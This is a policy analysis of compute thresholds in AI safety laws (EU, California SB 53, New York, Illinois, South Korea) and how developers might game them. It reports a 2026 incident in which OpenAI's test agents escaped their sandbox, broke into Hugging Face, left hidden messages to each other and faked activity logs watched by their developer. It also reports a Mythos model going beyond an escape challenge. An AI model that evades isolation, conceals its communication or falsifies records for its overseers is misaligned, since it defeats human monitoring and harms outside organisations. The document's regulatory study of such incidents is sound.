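The gains can be large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reports a similar pattern for Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly identical loss and scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal index of capability tests. The tests were run with different settings, so small differences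 may mean little, but the settings are unlikely to explain a 22-point gap.

Both the EU and California count the compute used for reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot leave it out of the total. But an operation used for reinforcement learning may add more ability than one used for pretraining. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than o3 but scored lower, at 137. GPT-4.5 was also on the May 2026 list of models above 10^26 operations, while o3 was not. If those estimates are right, a law with California's threshold would treat GPT-4.5 as a frontier model but not o3, even though o3 is stronger. Epoch says it cannot estimate o3's compute from its scores, so the true total could be higher than people assume.

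Epoch AI found that the industry's best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning. The timing doesn't prove that these developments caused the faster growth, but it is what we would expect if developers had found a more efficient way to improve models than making pretraining runs bigger.

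### Inference compute

A user can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it use more compute on each request. The model can write out a longer chain of reasoning, or attempt the problem 100 times so that software can pick the most common answer. These methods don't change the model's parameters, so they add nothing to its training compute.

Answering a question takes far less compute than training, even with many attempts. A model with 50 billion active parameters that makes 100 attempts at a problem, writing 10,000 tokens each time, uses 10^17 FLOP at 2 operations per parameter per token. That is a hundred-millionth of the EU's 10^25 threshold. A developer or a customer can easily use that much compute on an important question.

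Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that an ability needing 10^26 training operations when a model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 if the model can sample repeatedly and reason for longer. This hundredfold reduction is an illustration, not a measured result, and it will not hold for every task. Picking the best of many answers works well in mathematics or programming, where software can often check them, but it helps much less when nobody can tell which answer is right. Ansari also points to software that gives a model tools and a lasting memory. The resulting agent can do things the model cannot do alone, with no extra training.

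The extra computation adds to the cost of every request, which limits how widely people use it. That limit weakens as the price of running models falls. If a difficult task costs $1,000 in inference today and the price falls 13-fold a year, it will cost about $6 in two years. Over that time, a model can stay in the same legal category while its most capable mode of use goes from a research expense to something an ordinary customer can afford.

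The EU can respond to this better than the American states, because the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 based on its capabilities. A threshold based on inference compute would be awkward to set, because the developer may not know how much computing its customers will use, and may never find out if the parameters are public.

### Disagreement over which models California covers

Experts who explained SB 53 to the public disagreed about whether it covered any model. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* states that no current foundation model meets the threshold, which it puts "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs. About two weeks after the governor signed the bill, the Carnegie Endowment published *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, in which Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) report outside estimates that a few models exceeded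 the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. They expected other big laboratories to follow soon.

The Carnegie account fits the evidence better. Epoch had already estimated with high confidence that Grok-3's training compute was more than four times the threshold, and dozens of other models were within a factor of ten of it. Neither is consistent with a gap of several orders of magnitude.

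Brookings also names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft among the five to eight companies it says the law covers. That is hard to reconcile with there being no frontier models, because high revenue alone does not bring a company under the law. Starting a large enough training run could have brought each of these companies under it, but Brookings does not make that argument.

Outsiders were still guessing at models' training compute in 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos model, quotes researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess that training took about 10^27 FLOP, which he based on the company's overall supply of computing. The analysis found no reliable estimates for recent models to check this against. If the guess is right, Mythos used about ten times the compute set by California's threshold, while most of Anthropic's other 2026 models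 are under it.

SB 53 does little to clear this up. Developers have to publish some facts about each new frontier model, but not its training compute. Publishing the kind of report the law requires doesn't prove that a model was over the threshold, since a company can do so voluntarily. The developer knows whether it is covered, and the Attorney General can investigate, but a researcher or journalist usually cannot tell whether a missing report is a breach of the law. *Trust but Verify*, a November report for Carnegie by Singer and colleagues, still lists the choice of which companies to cover among the design decisions facing California.

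### Whether a rough filter is good enough

Supporters of compute thresholds answer much of this by arguing that a first filter only has to be roughly right, so a few mistakes near the line are acceptable. Ansari thinks training compute no longer determines ability at the frontier but still accepts thresholds as a useful first screen. McCandlish thinks regulators should look at capabilities and at how much AI is speeding up research, but he regards compute as an essential part of AI research.

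A fixed compute line works reasonably well for identifying companies. A laboratory that builds leading models tends to build at least one very large one, and one is enough to qualify under SB 53. Anthropic probably qualifies despite its efficiency. Better algorithms don't necessarily keep a company's biggest models small, because the company can use the savings to train a more capable model with the same amount of computing. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next big pretraining run will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations, a quarter of what he had expected but still far above the threshold.

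A fixed compute line works badly for identifying models. If most of the Claude models released in 2026 were below 10^26, and some of those had advanced the frontier, the line missed some of the models it was meant to find, not just a few borderline cases. McCandlish warned that a 10^26 threshold used alone could miss capable models, and blamed it for leaving the 2026 break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face outside the rules. All the models above the line in Epoch's May 2026 list were from 2025.

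Suppose a company as efficient as Anthropic had never trained a very large model, and its only model took 8 × 10^25 operations but was the best in the world at finding software vulnerabilities. The company would have none of the duties of a frontier developer in California, New York or Illinois, however much revenue it had. In the EU, the same model would be in the upper tier, and the Commission could still designate it even if it had taken only 8 × 10^24 operations. California has no such second check for models below its compute threshold.

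Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, giving regulators time to adjust. The link may well have weakened gradually, but the American threshold has not changed. A change based on California's first review would probably not take effect until January 2028. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take slightly less than 10^24 by then.

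## Why California's frontier law did not reach the 2026 agent break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and at least one stronger model that OpenAI had not yet released. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. But Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

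"Threshold" could refer to the law's definition of a frontier model or to its definition of a reportable incident. If every model involved took less than 10^26 operations to train, none was a frontier model and the duty to report did not apply. If at least one took more, the break-in still had to be a type of incident that the law covers. Lowering the compute threshold would bring more models under the law but would not change which incidents it covers.

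### Were OpenAI and its models covered?

OpenAI is almost certainly a large frontier developer. Epoch's May 2026 list put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 above 10^26, and the company's revenue is far above $500 million. Governor Newsom seems to agree, since his *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed in September, refers to "recently reported incidents from large frontier developers".

The models are harder to classify. OpenAI does not appear to have published the training compute of GPT-5.6 Sol or the unreleased model, and Epoch's list is too old to include either. Their ability is weak evidence that they were trained with more than 10^26 operations, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below that threshold and some of those advanced the state of the art.

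However, the duty to report applies if an incident involves even one frontier model. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a Bloomberg report that three models took part. The compute threshold therefore exempted the break-in from this duty only if all three were below it. In that case, SB 53 would have encouraged OpenAI to report the break-in but not required it to.

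### Was it a critical safety incident?

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The table paraphrases them from the California Legislature's *Bill Text* and applies each to the break-in, assuming at least one of the models was a frontier model.

| Kind of incident | Harm or risk required | Did the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, or changing or stealing them | Death or bodily injury | No |
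| A catastrophic risk that materialises | Harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | No |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | No |
| A frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguably |

OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody has reported a death or injury. The break-in was far too small to count as a catastrophe, although it resembled two of the scenarios in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control.

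The deception clause is different because it requires no harm. Mission Local, citing an investigation by the research organisation METR, reports that the agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking the logs was a fairly clear attempt to deceive OpenAI, which was monitoring them.

It is less clear whether the deception showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. About 700 agents joined an attack on an outside company without being told to, and a similar group with a more harmful aim could do a great deal of damage. But these agents were essentially after the answers to a test, and Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help. SB 53 doesn't specify how large an increase has to be, and the developer makes the first judgement when it decides whether to file a report.

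### The exclusion for evaluations

SB 53 excludes evaluations only in its deception clause, so a test that killed someone through a loss of control would still be reportable. KQED was therefore too broad in reporting that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, as was Mission Local in describing the reporting rules as limited to incidents outside an evaluation. The reporting rules also cover some incidents involving models that are not yet on sale, because a report must state whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model.

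Even within the deception clause, the exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to get around its controls. According to KQED, OpenAI's evaluation measured how good the models were at hacking, and the company had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* adds that the agents were not instructed to target Hugging Face and that they circumvented controls meant to isolate them. It is not obvious that this evaluation of hacking skill was also designed to elicit deception of the developer.

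OpenAI could answer that avoiding detection is part of hacking, so a realistic hacking test will also lead agents to hide what they do. That argument would be good if the agents had hidden only from the defenders of a practice target, but it is weaker if they falsified records that OpenAI itself relied on.

KQED also describes a test of Anthropic's Mythos model that is closer to what the exclusion seems to be for. A researcher challenged an early version to break out of an isolated system and send a message back, and it did. Mythos then went further than the challenge required, and the exclusion fits that behaviour less well than it fits the escape the researcher had asked for.

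### What the state and reporters said

KQED said OpenAI did not have to report the break-in because the law covers only incidents that cause injury or catastrophic harm, and because it excludes evaluations. The first reason is correct for three of the four kinds of incident, but not for the fourth, which the deception clause covers. The exclusion for evaluations probably doesn't apply to the break-in.

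In the remark Mission Local quotes, Snow does not say which threshold the hack failed to meet. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services later told the site that SB 53 is not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. That statement is about the type of incident rather than the size of the model, so the office was probably relying on the definition of a critical safety incident.

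Snow also gave the state's view before METR's findings came out in late August, including those on the faked logs, so the best public evidence for applying the deception clause was not yet available. The spokesperson's later statement, as Mission Local reports it, does not address the clause.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, made a more ambiguous comment at the same hearing. She said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met SB 53's "thresholds" when it passed. Mission Local understood this to mean the level of threat that triggers an incident report, but that level applies to incidents, so a company couldn't have met or missed it when the bill passed. Bauer-Kahan may well have meant the compute threshold. If so, her comment conflicts with Epoch's estimate that xAI's Grok-3 was already well above 10^26. The Assembly's background paper for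 the hearing also used "frontier" in its ordinary sense of the most advanced AI, which makes this kind of confusion easy. Bauer-Kahan added that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

### What the November review recommended

In September, Newsom ordered the Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws by 16 November. This was separate from the Department of Technology's annual review of SB 53's definitions. The order listed four subjects, including independent inspectors inside the laboratories of large frontier developers, independent checks on the documents companies file, and a "kill switch" for frontier models.

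The remaining subject was widening the definition of critical safety incidents to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" like those recently reported. The order did not mention the compute threshold, although the agency was free to go beyond the list. Newsom evidently thought the definition of an incident needed to change.

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that it blamed SB 53's reliance on the compute threshold for leaving the break-in outside the law. The proposals listed in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the official announcement of the report, do not include a new compute threshold. They are:

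- baseline safety standards, set by the state, for all AI companies
- independent testing during a model's training, development and deployment
- wider reporting of safety incidents
- verified plans for containing and shutting down a model, with power for the state to order a shutdown in an emergency
- power to limit the use of AI that designs its own successors without human input

The first proposal, standards for all AI companies, fits McCandlish's account because the standards would apply whether or not a company had ever trained a model with 10^26 operations. Taken literally, they would also apply to a three-person start-up with one small model, the kind of company the existing threshold was meant to exempt. The proposal may be narrower than that, since the announcement elsewhere describes independent oversight of "powerful AI models", but it does not define "powerful".

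The emergency power would depend less on size. Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, describes it as a power over systems that state officials deem dangerous, for use when a company refuses to contain them. Such a power could cover OpenAI's agents regardless of their training compute, but Hugging Face had already stopped the attack before anyone outside OpenAI linked the agents to it.

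These changes would need new legislation. The announcement does not specify which companies would have to report incidents under the wider rules, or whether the duty would still apply only to frontier models. For a case like this one, the scope of the duty matters as much as the new definition of an incident.

### Which definition kept the break-in out

The table shows whether OpenAI would have had to report the break-in under different versions of SB 53. Because the models' training compute is unknown, it gives both possibilities.

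| Change to SB 53 | If at least one model was above 10^26 | If every model was below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Only if the deception clause applied | No |
| Lower the compute threshold until it covers the models | Only if the deception clause applied | Only if the deception clause applied |
| Make loss of control reportable without an injury | Yes | No |
| Make both changes | Yes | Yes |

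Lowering the compute threshold alone would not have made the break-in clearly reportable. The evidence therefore suggests that the law did not reach it mainly because of how the law defines an incident. The Office of Emergency Services appears to have relied on that definition, and Newsom's order was meant to change it.

McCandlish's explanation could still be partly right. If every model involved was trained with less than 10^26 operations, the compute threshold would have excluded the break-in even under a much wider definition of an incident. Confirming this would require OpenAI's compute figures, which the company may have given to the state privately. Mission Local reports that SB 53 also failed to cover incidents in which models from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The compute threshold may have mattered more in Anthropic's cases, because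 many of its models are below it.

The law may also have covered the break-in. If one of the models was trained with more than 10^26 operations and the faked logs showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, OpenAI had to report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. That reading is reasonable, but the compute figure is unknown, the wording on risk is vague, and the office that receives the reports did not adopt this reading.

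A report under SB 53 would have given the state some information, but the public would have learned very little from it. The law requires only a short, plain description of what happened and exempts these reports from California's public records law. The public learned about the break-in because Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July and OpenAI admitted its part a few days later. METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, then investigated with OpenAI's permission and on its terms. Their investigation covered 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. The Carnegie report that Ziosi co-wrote recommends that California ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. A wider definition alone would not achieve this.

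### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. He told Mission Local that there were "multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". The argument that the bill would have covered the incident is much stronger than the argument that it would have covered the models.

SB 1047 would have covered only models that also count as frontier models under SB 53. In AGORA's copy of the bill, the original definition, with its 10^26 threshold and $100 million cost test, stays in force until at least January 2027. Fine-tuned models count only if they come from a covered model.

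Because SB 1047 had a cost test, it would not have covered some models that are frontier models under SB 53. If computing became half as expensive between 2024 and 2026, a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have cost less than $100 million. It would be a frontier model under SB 53, but SB 1047 would not have covered it.

SB 1047's definition of an incident was much wider. The bill, as the California Legislature passed it, required developers to report each "artificial intelligence safety incident" affecting a covered model to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning about it. An incident was an event that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The added risk could come from a model acting on its own without a user's request, or from a critical failure of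 the developer's controls. The definition did not require anyone to be hurt, and it did not exclude evaluations.

The break-in fits that description well. OpenAI could still have disputed whether it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, but would have had a harder time justifying silence than under SB 53. So Wiener is probably right if at least one of the models passed both the compute and cost tests. Otherwise, SB 1047 would not have covered the break-in either.

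Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI, another supporter of SB 1047, told Mission Local that the bill would have let the state start setting up mandatory audits and required companies to do more to prevent a loss of control. A former OpenAI employee estimated that it would have sped up state policy by about two years. Those benefits would apply whether or not this incident was reportable, but they still depend on the definition of a covered model, because SB 1047 required audits and shutdown controls only from developers whose models met it.

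## How one model fares under several laws, and what developers gain from a label

The EU, three US states and South Korea all use training compute to decide which models need extra safety measures. Even so, a developer can have many duties for a model in one of these places and none in another. South Korea's law differs most from the others because it adds two conditions to the compute threshold.

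### South Korea's three conditions

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The president had signed the decree that fills in its details a day earlier, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea*. The Act places safety duties on the developers of very advanced systems. A system has to meet all three of the decree's conditions, as reported by 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*:

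- its training took at least 10^26 operations in total
- it uses state-of-the-art AI technology
- it could have broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or fundamental rights

The South Korean government chose the first figure partly because the United States already used it. Under the second condition, a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations drops out of the Korean category once its technology is no longer state of the art, whereas in California it stays a frontier model until the legislature changes the law. The condition keeps the Korean category up to date but makes it somewhat vaguer than a numerical threshold alone would be.

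When the Act took effect, the government believed that no model in South Korea or abroad met the conditions, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). Epoch AI lists three models with estimates above 10^26, all released in 2025. Either the government did not accept those estimates or it thought the models did not meet one of the other conditions.

Developers of covered systems must manage risks throughout a system's life. According to Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, they must also update their risk assessments every quarter and assign this work to people outside the development, business and marketing teams. They have 24 hours to report a safety incident to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Some of these details come from non-binding ministry guidelines.

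A company that substantially modifies someone else's covered system can take on these duties. One of Eichen's examples of such a modification appears to be retraining at least a third of the parameters. The EU's one-third test measures compute instead. Ordinary fine-tuning can adjust every parameter while using far less than 1% of the original compute, so the two tests can give very different results.

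The penalties are small. The ministry can fine a company at most 30 million won (about $20,000), and only if the company ignores an order to correct a problem. For at least the first year, the ministry is generally not investigating or fining anyone, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

### Three models under five laws

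The three hypothetical models below all generate text and can do a wide range of tasks. They are released in all five places in early 2027, when the New York and Illinois laws will be in force. Their developers are American companies with no affiliates and no offices in the EU or South Korea, and none of them has trained a larger model.

- **Model A** took 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. A small company publishes it under a free licence and earns nothing from it.
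- **Model B** took 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It is a closed model from a company with $2 billion in annual revenue.
- **Model C** took 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It is a closed model from a start-up with $50 million in annual revenue, mostly from AI services.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Lower tier, with only a copyright policy and a training summary | Upper tier | Upper tier |
| California | No duties | No duties | Lighter tier; incident reports within 15 days |
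| New York | No duties | No duties | Lighter tier; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois | No duties | No duties | Lighter tier, including incident reports |
| South Korea: safety duties | None | None | All, if the model meets the other two conditions |
| South Korea: local representative | Probably not needed | Needed | Needed |

The laws differ most on Model B. It is at three times the EU's systemic-risk threshold, so its developer must notify the Commission, test the model, assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. The developer has no duties under these laws in the three US states, because the model is at less than a third of their threshold. The developer's $2 billion in revenue doesn't change this, since the revenue test applies only to companies that have trained, or started to train, a frontier model.

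Model C's developer has one-fortieth of that revenue but the same duties in the EU. The American laws take its size into account. Under them, the developer must publish basic facts about the model and report critical safety incidents, but it does not need a risk framework or, in Illinois, an auditor. If Model B's developer had trained Model C, it would have been a large frontier developer in all three states, with all the heavier duties as they come into force. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, many of the heavier duties in Illinois begin in 2028.

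AGORA's copy of SB 53 defines a frontier developer without mentioning revenue, so the law can cover the start-up that developed Model C. CSIS, however, describes the law as covering only models whose developers had at least $500 million in revenue, which would exclude the start-up.

The start-up faces no civil penalty in California for breaking the rules on reports and incidents, but in the EU it could be fined up to €15 million, roughly a third of its annual revenue. The maximum EU fine for Model B's developer is 3% of revenue, or about $60 million.

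South Korea's rule on local representatives also has financial thresholds, and the one for AI revenue is far below the American $500 million. A foreign company with no Korean office needs a representative if its total revenue reaches 1 trillion won ($662 million), its revenue from AI services reaches 10 billion won ($6.6 million), or it has a million daily users in the country. The start-up counts as small in California but is well above South Korea's threshold for AI revenue. South Korea also requires companies that offer generative AI to tell users about it, whatever the model's size. This duty falls on the service provider, so it would apply to a chatbot company that used Model A rather than to the company that published the model.

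The laws also differ in what they count as an incident. Suppose thieves copy Model C's parameters and nobody is hurt. The EU's voluntary code of practice gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to CSIS. In California and New York, stolen parameters are a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury, so the start-up would not have to report this theft.

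### What a developer could gain

Differences like these make regulatory arbitrage possible, which means arranging a model, company or release so that lighter rules apply. The table covers five steps a developer might consider.

| Step | EU | US states | South Korea | Voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call a release an update or a preview | Tier unchanged | Model's status unchanged | Compute condition unchanged | Can decide whether the company publishes a safety report |
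| Withhold the compute figure | The Commission must still get it for models above 10^25 | Allowed; status unchanged | Status unchanged | Harder for outsiders to check a claim |
| Keep the model internal | May avoid the duties | Avoids the public report on the model | May avoid the duties | Little effect on the Seoul commitments, which also cover training |
| Delay or skip an EU release | Postpones or avoids the duties | No effect | No effect | No effect |
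| Keep revenue under $500 million | Tier unchanged | Avoids the heavier duties | Safety duties unchanged | No effect |

The first step, renaming the model, is the easiest and least effective. Model C is a frontier model in California whether the start-up calls it "C 2", "C update" or "C preview", because the law's definition depends on the number of operations used in training.

A model's name could still affect what happens at release. SB 53 requires a report for each new frontier model and each "substantially modified version" of an existing one, but it doesn't define "substantially". A large frontier developer sets its own standard for this, which it must explain in its published framework and then follow. The start-up has no such framework, so outsiders wouldn't know what standard it used.

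The label "preview" is a little more useful. SB 53 does not treat a model as deployed when a developer gives it to a third party mainly for development or evaluation. This exception clearly covers a trial by outside safety testers, but not a public preview that customers use for their own work. If 50 business customers get early access in return for feedback, whether the model counts as deployed depends on the main purpose of the arrangement, and calling it a preview would be at best weak evidence of that purpose.

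Updates can matter for safety however the law classifies them. Brundage and colleagues report that some companies change their products without first giving outside assessors a chance to update their risk assessments. The change may be further training or a new way of coordinating several copies of the same model. They suggest automated tests that detect when a model offered online has changed significantly, because it would be excessive for outsiders to review every change.

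### "Not a frontier model"

Labels have mattered more where companies follow rules they wrote themselves. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, the document in which it usually reports a model's safety tests. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get a separate card because it was not a frontier model.

Whether that was true depends on the definition. GPT-4.1 was weaker than the best reasoning models of the time, so it did not meet the standard in the Seoul commitments. But it almost certainly outperformed the models that had been widely deployed for a year, which would make it a frontier model under the definition of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI helped found.

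OpenAI's explanation was reasonable, but it supports a shorter card for GPT-4.1 better than it supports having none. When OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT in May, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the model brought no new ways of interacting and did not surpass o3 in intelligence. A company that has already tested a stronger model has less to learn from testing a weaker one. OpenAI also published some of GPT-4.1's safety results that month. But customers had been using the model for weeks by then, and a less intelligent model can still behave worse in particular ways.

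OpenAI originally described GPT-4.5 as not a frontier model in its February 2025 system card, but soon removed the line. OpenAI seems to have meant that GPT-4.5 was its largest model but was weaker than its reasoning models on most tests of dangerous capabilities. Epoch later estimated that GPT-4.5 was one of three models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If that estimate is right, GPT-4.5 is one of the few known models that meet California's definition of a frontier model. OpenAI gained nothing from saying otherwise, because it published the full system card anyway.

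Google instead used the word "experimental" for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it made available in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing the model card. The company told TechCrunch that it had not published a card because the release was experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, while Google maintained that it was keeping them. Testing an unfinished model on real users is a normal way to find faults, but the need for a safety report depends on how many people can use the model, and this one was open to the public.

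All three releases came before SB 53 and the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect. In California, a statement that a model is "not frontier" would now be no defence if its training had taken more than 10^26 operations. It could help somewhat in the EU, where a provider may argue that a model above 10^25 FLOP is not among the most advanced, but the provider would need evidence such as benchmark results. It might help most in South Korea, because a system that is not state of the art does not meet the second condition. Measures such as compute and revenue are harder to dispute, and Brundage and colleagues note that they are imperfect but often easier to administer and more predictable for companies.

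### A dispute over SB 53

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Fortune reported the dispute. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity risk, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI's own safety framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on harmful aims of its own. OpenAI had not put all of them in place. It replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the model had not shown this ability in its tests. OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

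The argument was about whether OpenAI had followed its framework. OpenAI might have been able to argue that the model was too small to be covered, since SB 53's framework duty applies only to frontier models and the company had not disclosed the model's training compute. It did not make that argument in the reported exchange. Perhaps the model was above the threshold, or the company did not want to claim that its newest coding model was outside a law on frontier safety.

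AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports mandatory transparency partly because it holds developers to their safety commitments. Developers who are held to their commitments also have a reason to write vaguer ones. Under SB 53, a company can reduce its duties more by rewording its framework than by renaming its model, although it has to publish a reason for any material change.

### Secret compute figures

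SB 53 allows developers to keep a model's training compute secret. This can prevent outsiders from working out the model's legal status, although it does not change that status.

Errors in compute estimates matter more when a model is close to a threshold. An error by a factor of 2.2, the average for Epoch's estimates from test scores, would put Model B somewhere between 1.4 × 10^25 and 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a range entirely above the EU's threshold and below the American one. Model C's range would be 9 × 10^25 to 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which crosses the American threshold, so a journalist who noticed that the start-up had published no report could not tell whether it had broken the law.

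Companies also want to keep their compute figures from competitors, regardless of regulation. New York may provide slightly more information, because it requires large frontier developers to file disclosure statements. 김 reports that the state had begun registering companies by November 2026. But according to the law firm Davis Polk, the statements cover contact details and ownership rather than compute, unless the state asks for more.

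### Keeping a model inside the company

A developer gives up sales by not releasing a model, so withholding one to avoid duties makes sense only if the model is very valuable for the company's own work, such as research on better models. The three legal systems treat unreleased models quite differently.

In California, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training, even if it never releases the model. A large frontier developer that keeps its model internal must still cover internal use in its framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks. It avoids only the public report required at release. If the start-up with Model C also kept its model internal, it would have no report to publish and, because its revenue is low, no summaries to send. That would leave little beyond incident reports, whistleblower protections and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic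 risk.

The EU's duties depend mainly on whether a model is placed on the market, and only some internal uses count as placement. The duties would probably not apply to a model used only for research.

South Korea's position is less certain because its Act covers companies that develop and "provide" AI. At a seminar in Seoul in November 2026, the lawyer Kang Ji-won warned that the word "provide" could leave a gap (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). Kang gave the example of a lender that builds its own AI to assess loan applications. The lender might argue that the Act does not apply to it because it provides customers with loans, not AI. Kang did not endorse that reading and wanted the law clarified to rule it out. A company that trained a 10^26 model and let only its own staff use it could make the same argument.

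Developers keep some strong models internal, including at least one of the models involved in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. This is poor evidence that they are trying to avoid the laws, since every model is internal before release, and some stay internal because they are unfinished, too expensive to run or too dangerous to sell.

### Leaving out the EU

A developer can avoid the EU's duties by keeping its model off the EU market, but it then gives up a very large market. For an open-weight model, a clear statement in the licence may be enough to keep it off. Staying out of the EU does not change the developer's duties under the American laws.

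From September 2024, Meta included such a clause in its licences for some Llama models that handle images as well as text, withholding the usual rights from people and companies based in the EU. Meta had blamed the unpredictability of European regulation, and its main concern was reportedly data protection law, especially as it applied to training on Europeans' posts.

The details fit that explanation better than an attempt to avoid the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Two months earlier, Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B, a text model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, without excluding the EU. The image models it later withheld were much smaller, with at most 90 billion parameters. The case does show that a developer will leave the EU out of a release when it dislikes the rules enough.

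The AI Act also gave developers two extra years to comply for models released before 2 August 2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after that date, on 7 August. If delaying compliance had been a high priority, OpenAI could easily have released the model a week earlier, unless it was not ready.

### Staying under $500 million

The revenue test matters only in the American states. It gives developers the weakest incentive to stay below a threshold, because they want more revenue. A frontier developer with $510 million a year would have to give up at least $10 million to return to the lighter tier, while the maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation. Fines in New York could once have equaled or exceeded that lost revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the state's maximum penalties were ten times as high before the 2026 amendments, at $10 million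 for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Postponing revenue is more plausible than refusing it. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company at $495 million in December could delay a few large invoices until January and stay in the lighter tier for another year. A company with fast-growing sales would gain only that year. Splitting the business would not work, because the law also counts affiliates' revenue.

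Companies can also try to get the revenue threshold changed. When California's legislators raised it to $500 million, any frontier developer with revenue between the old and new figures moved to the lighter tier without changing its model or limiting its sales.

### Has anyone trained a model just below a threshold?

There is no publicly documented case of a developer keeping a model just below a compute threshold to avoid legal duties. A few models have compute totals that would be consistent with this, but the other evidence about them is not.

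DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the closest to a threshold, at about 97% of the EU's 10^25 floating-point operations by the usual formula. Counting attention or later training could put it over. A developer trying to stay below the threshold would probably have left more room, and DeepSeek itself published the figures that let outsiders calculate the total. That total depends on the model's size and the amount of training text, which a company chooses according to its chips, budget and data.

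Anthropic's case is weaker still. Most of its 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, some considerably fewer, which the company attributes to better algorithms. It has also proposed a federal threshold of 10^25, which would cover more of its models.

Research on French companies shows what good evidence of avoidance looks like. Many French labour rules apply to firms with 50 or more employees, including duties to set up a works council and a health and safety committee. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but in France firms clustered just below 50 employees, and more than twice as many had 49 employees as had 50. They estimated from the size of this distortion that the rules cost firms about as much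 as a 2.3% tax on labour.

Any one company in that cluster may have 49 employees just because it needs 49 people. The evidence comes from having thousands of firms, an accurate employee count for each, and no other good reason for so many of them to stop at the same number.

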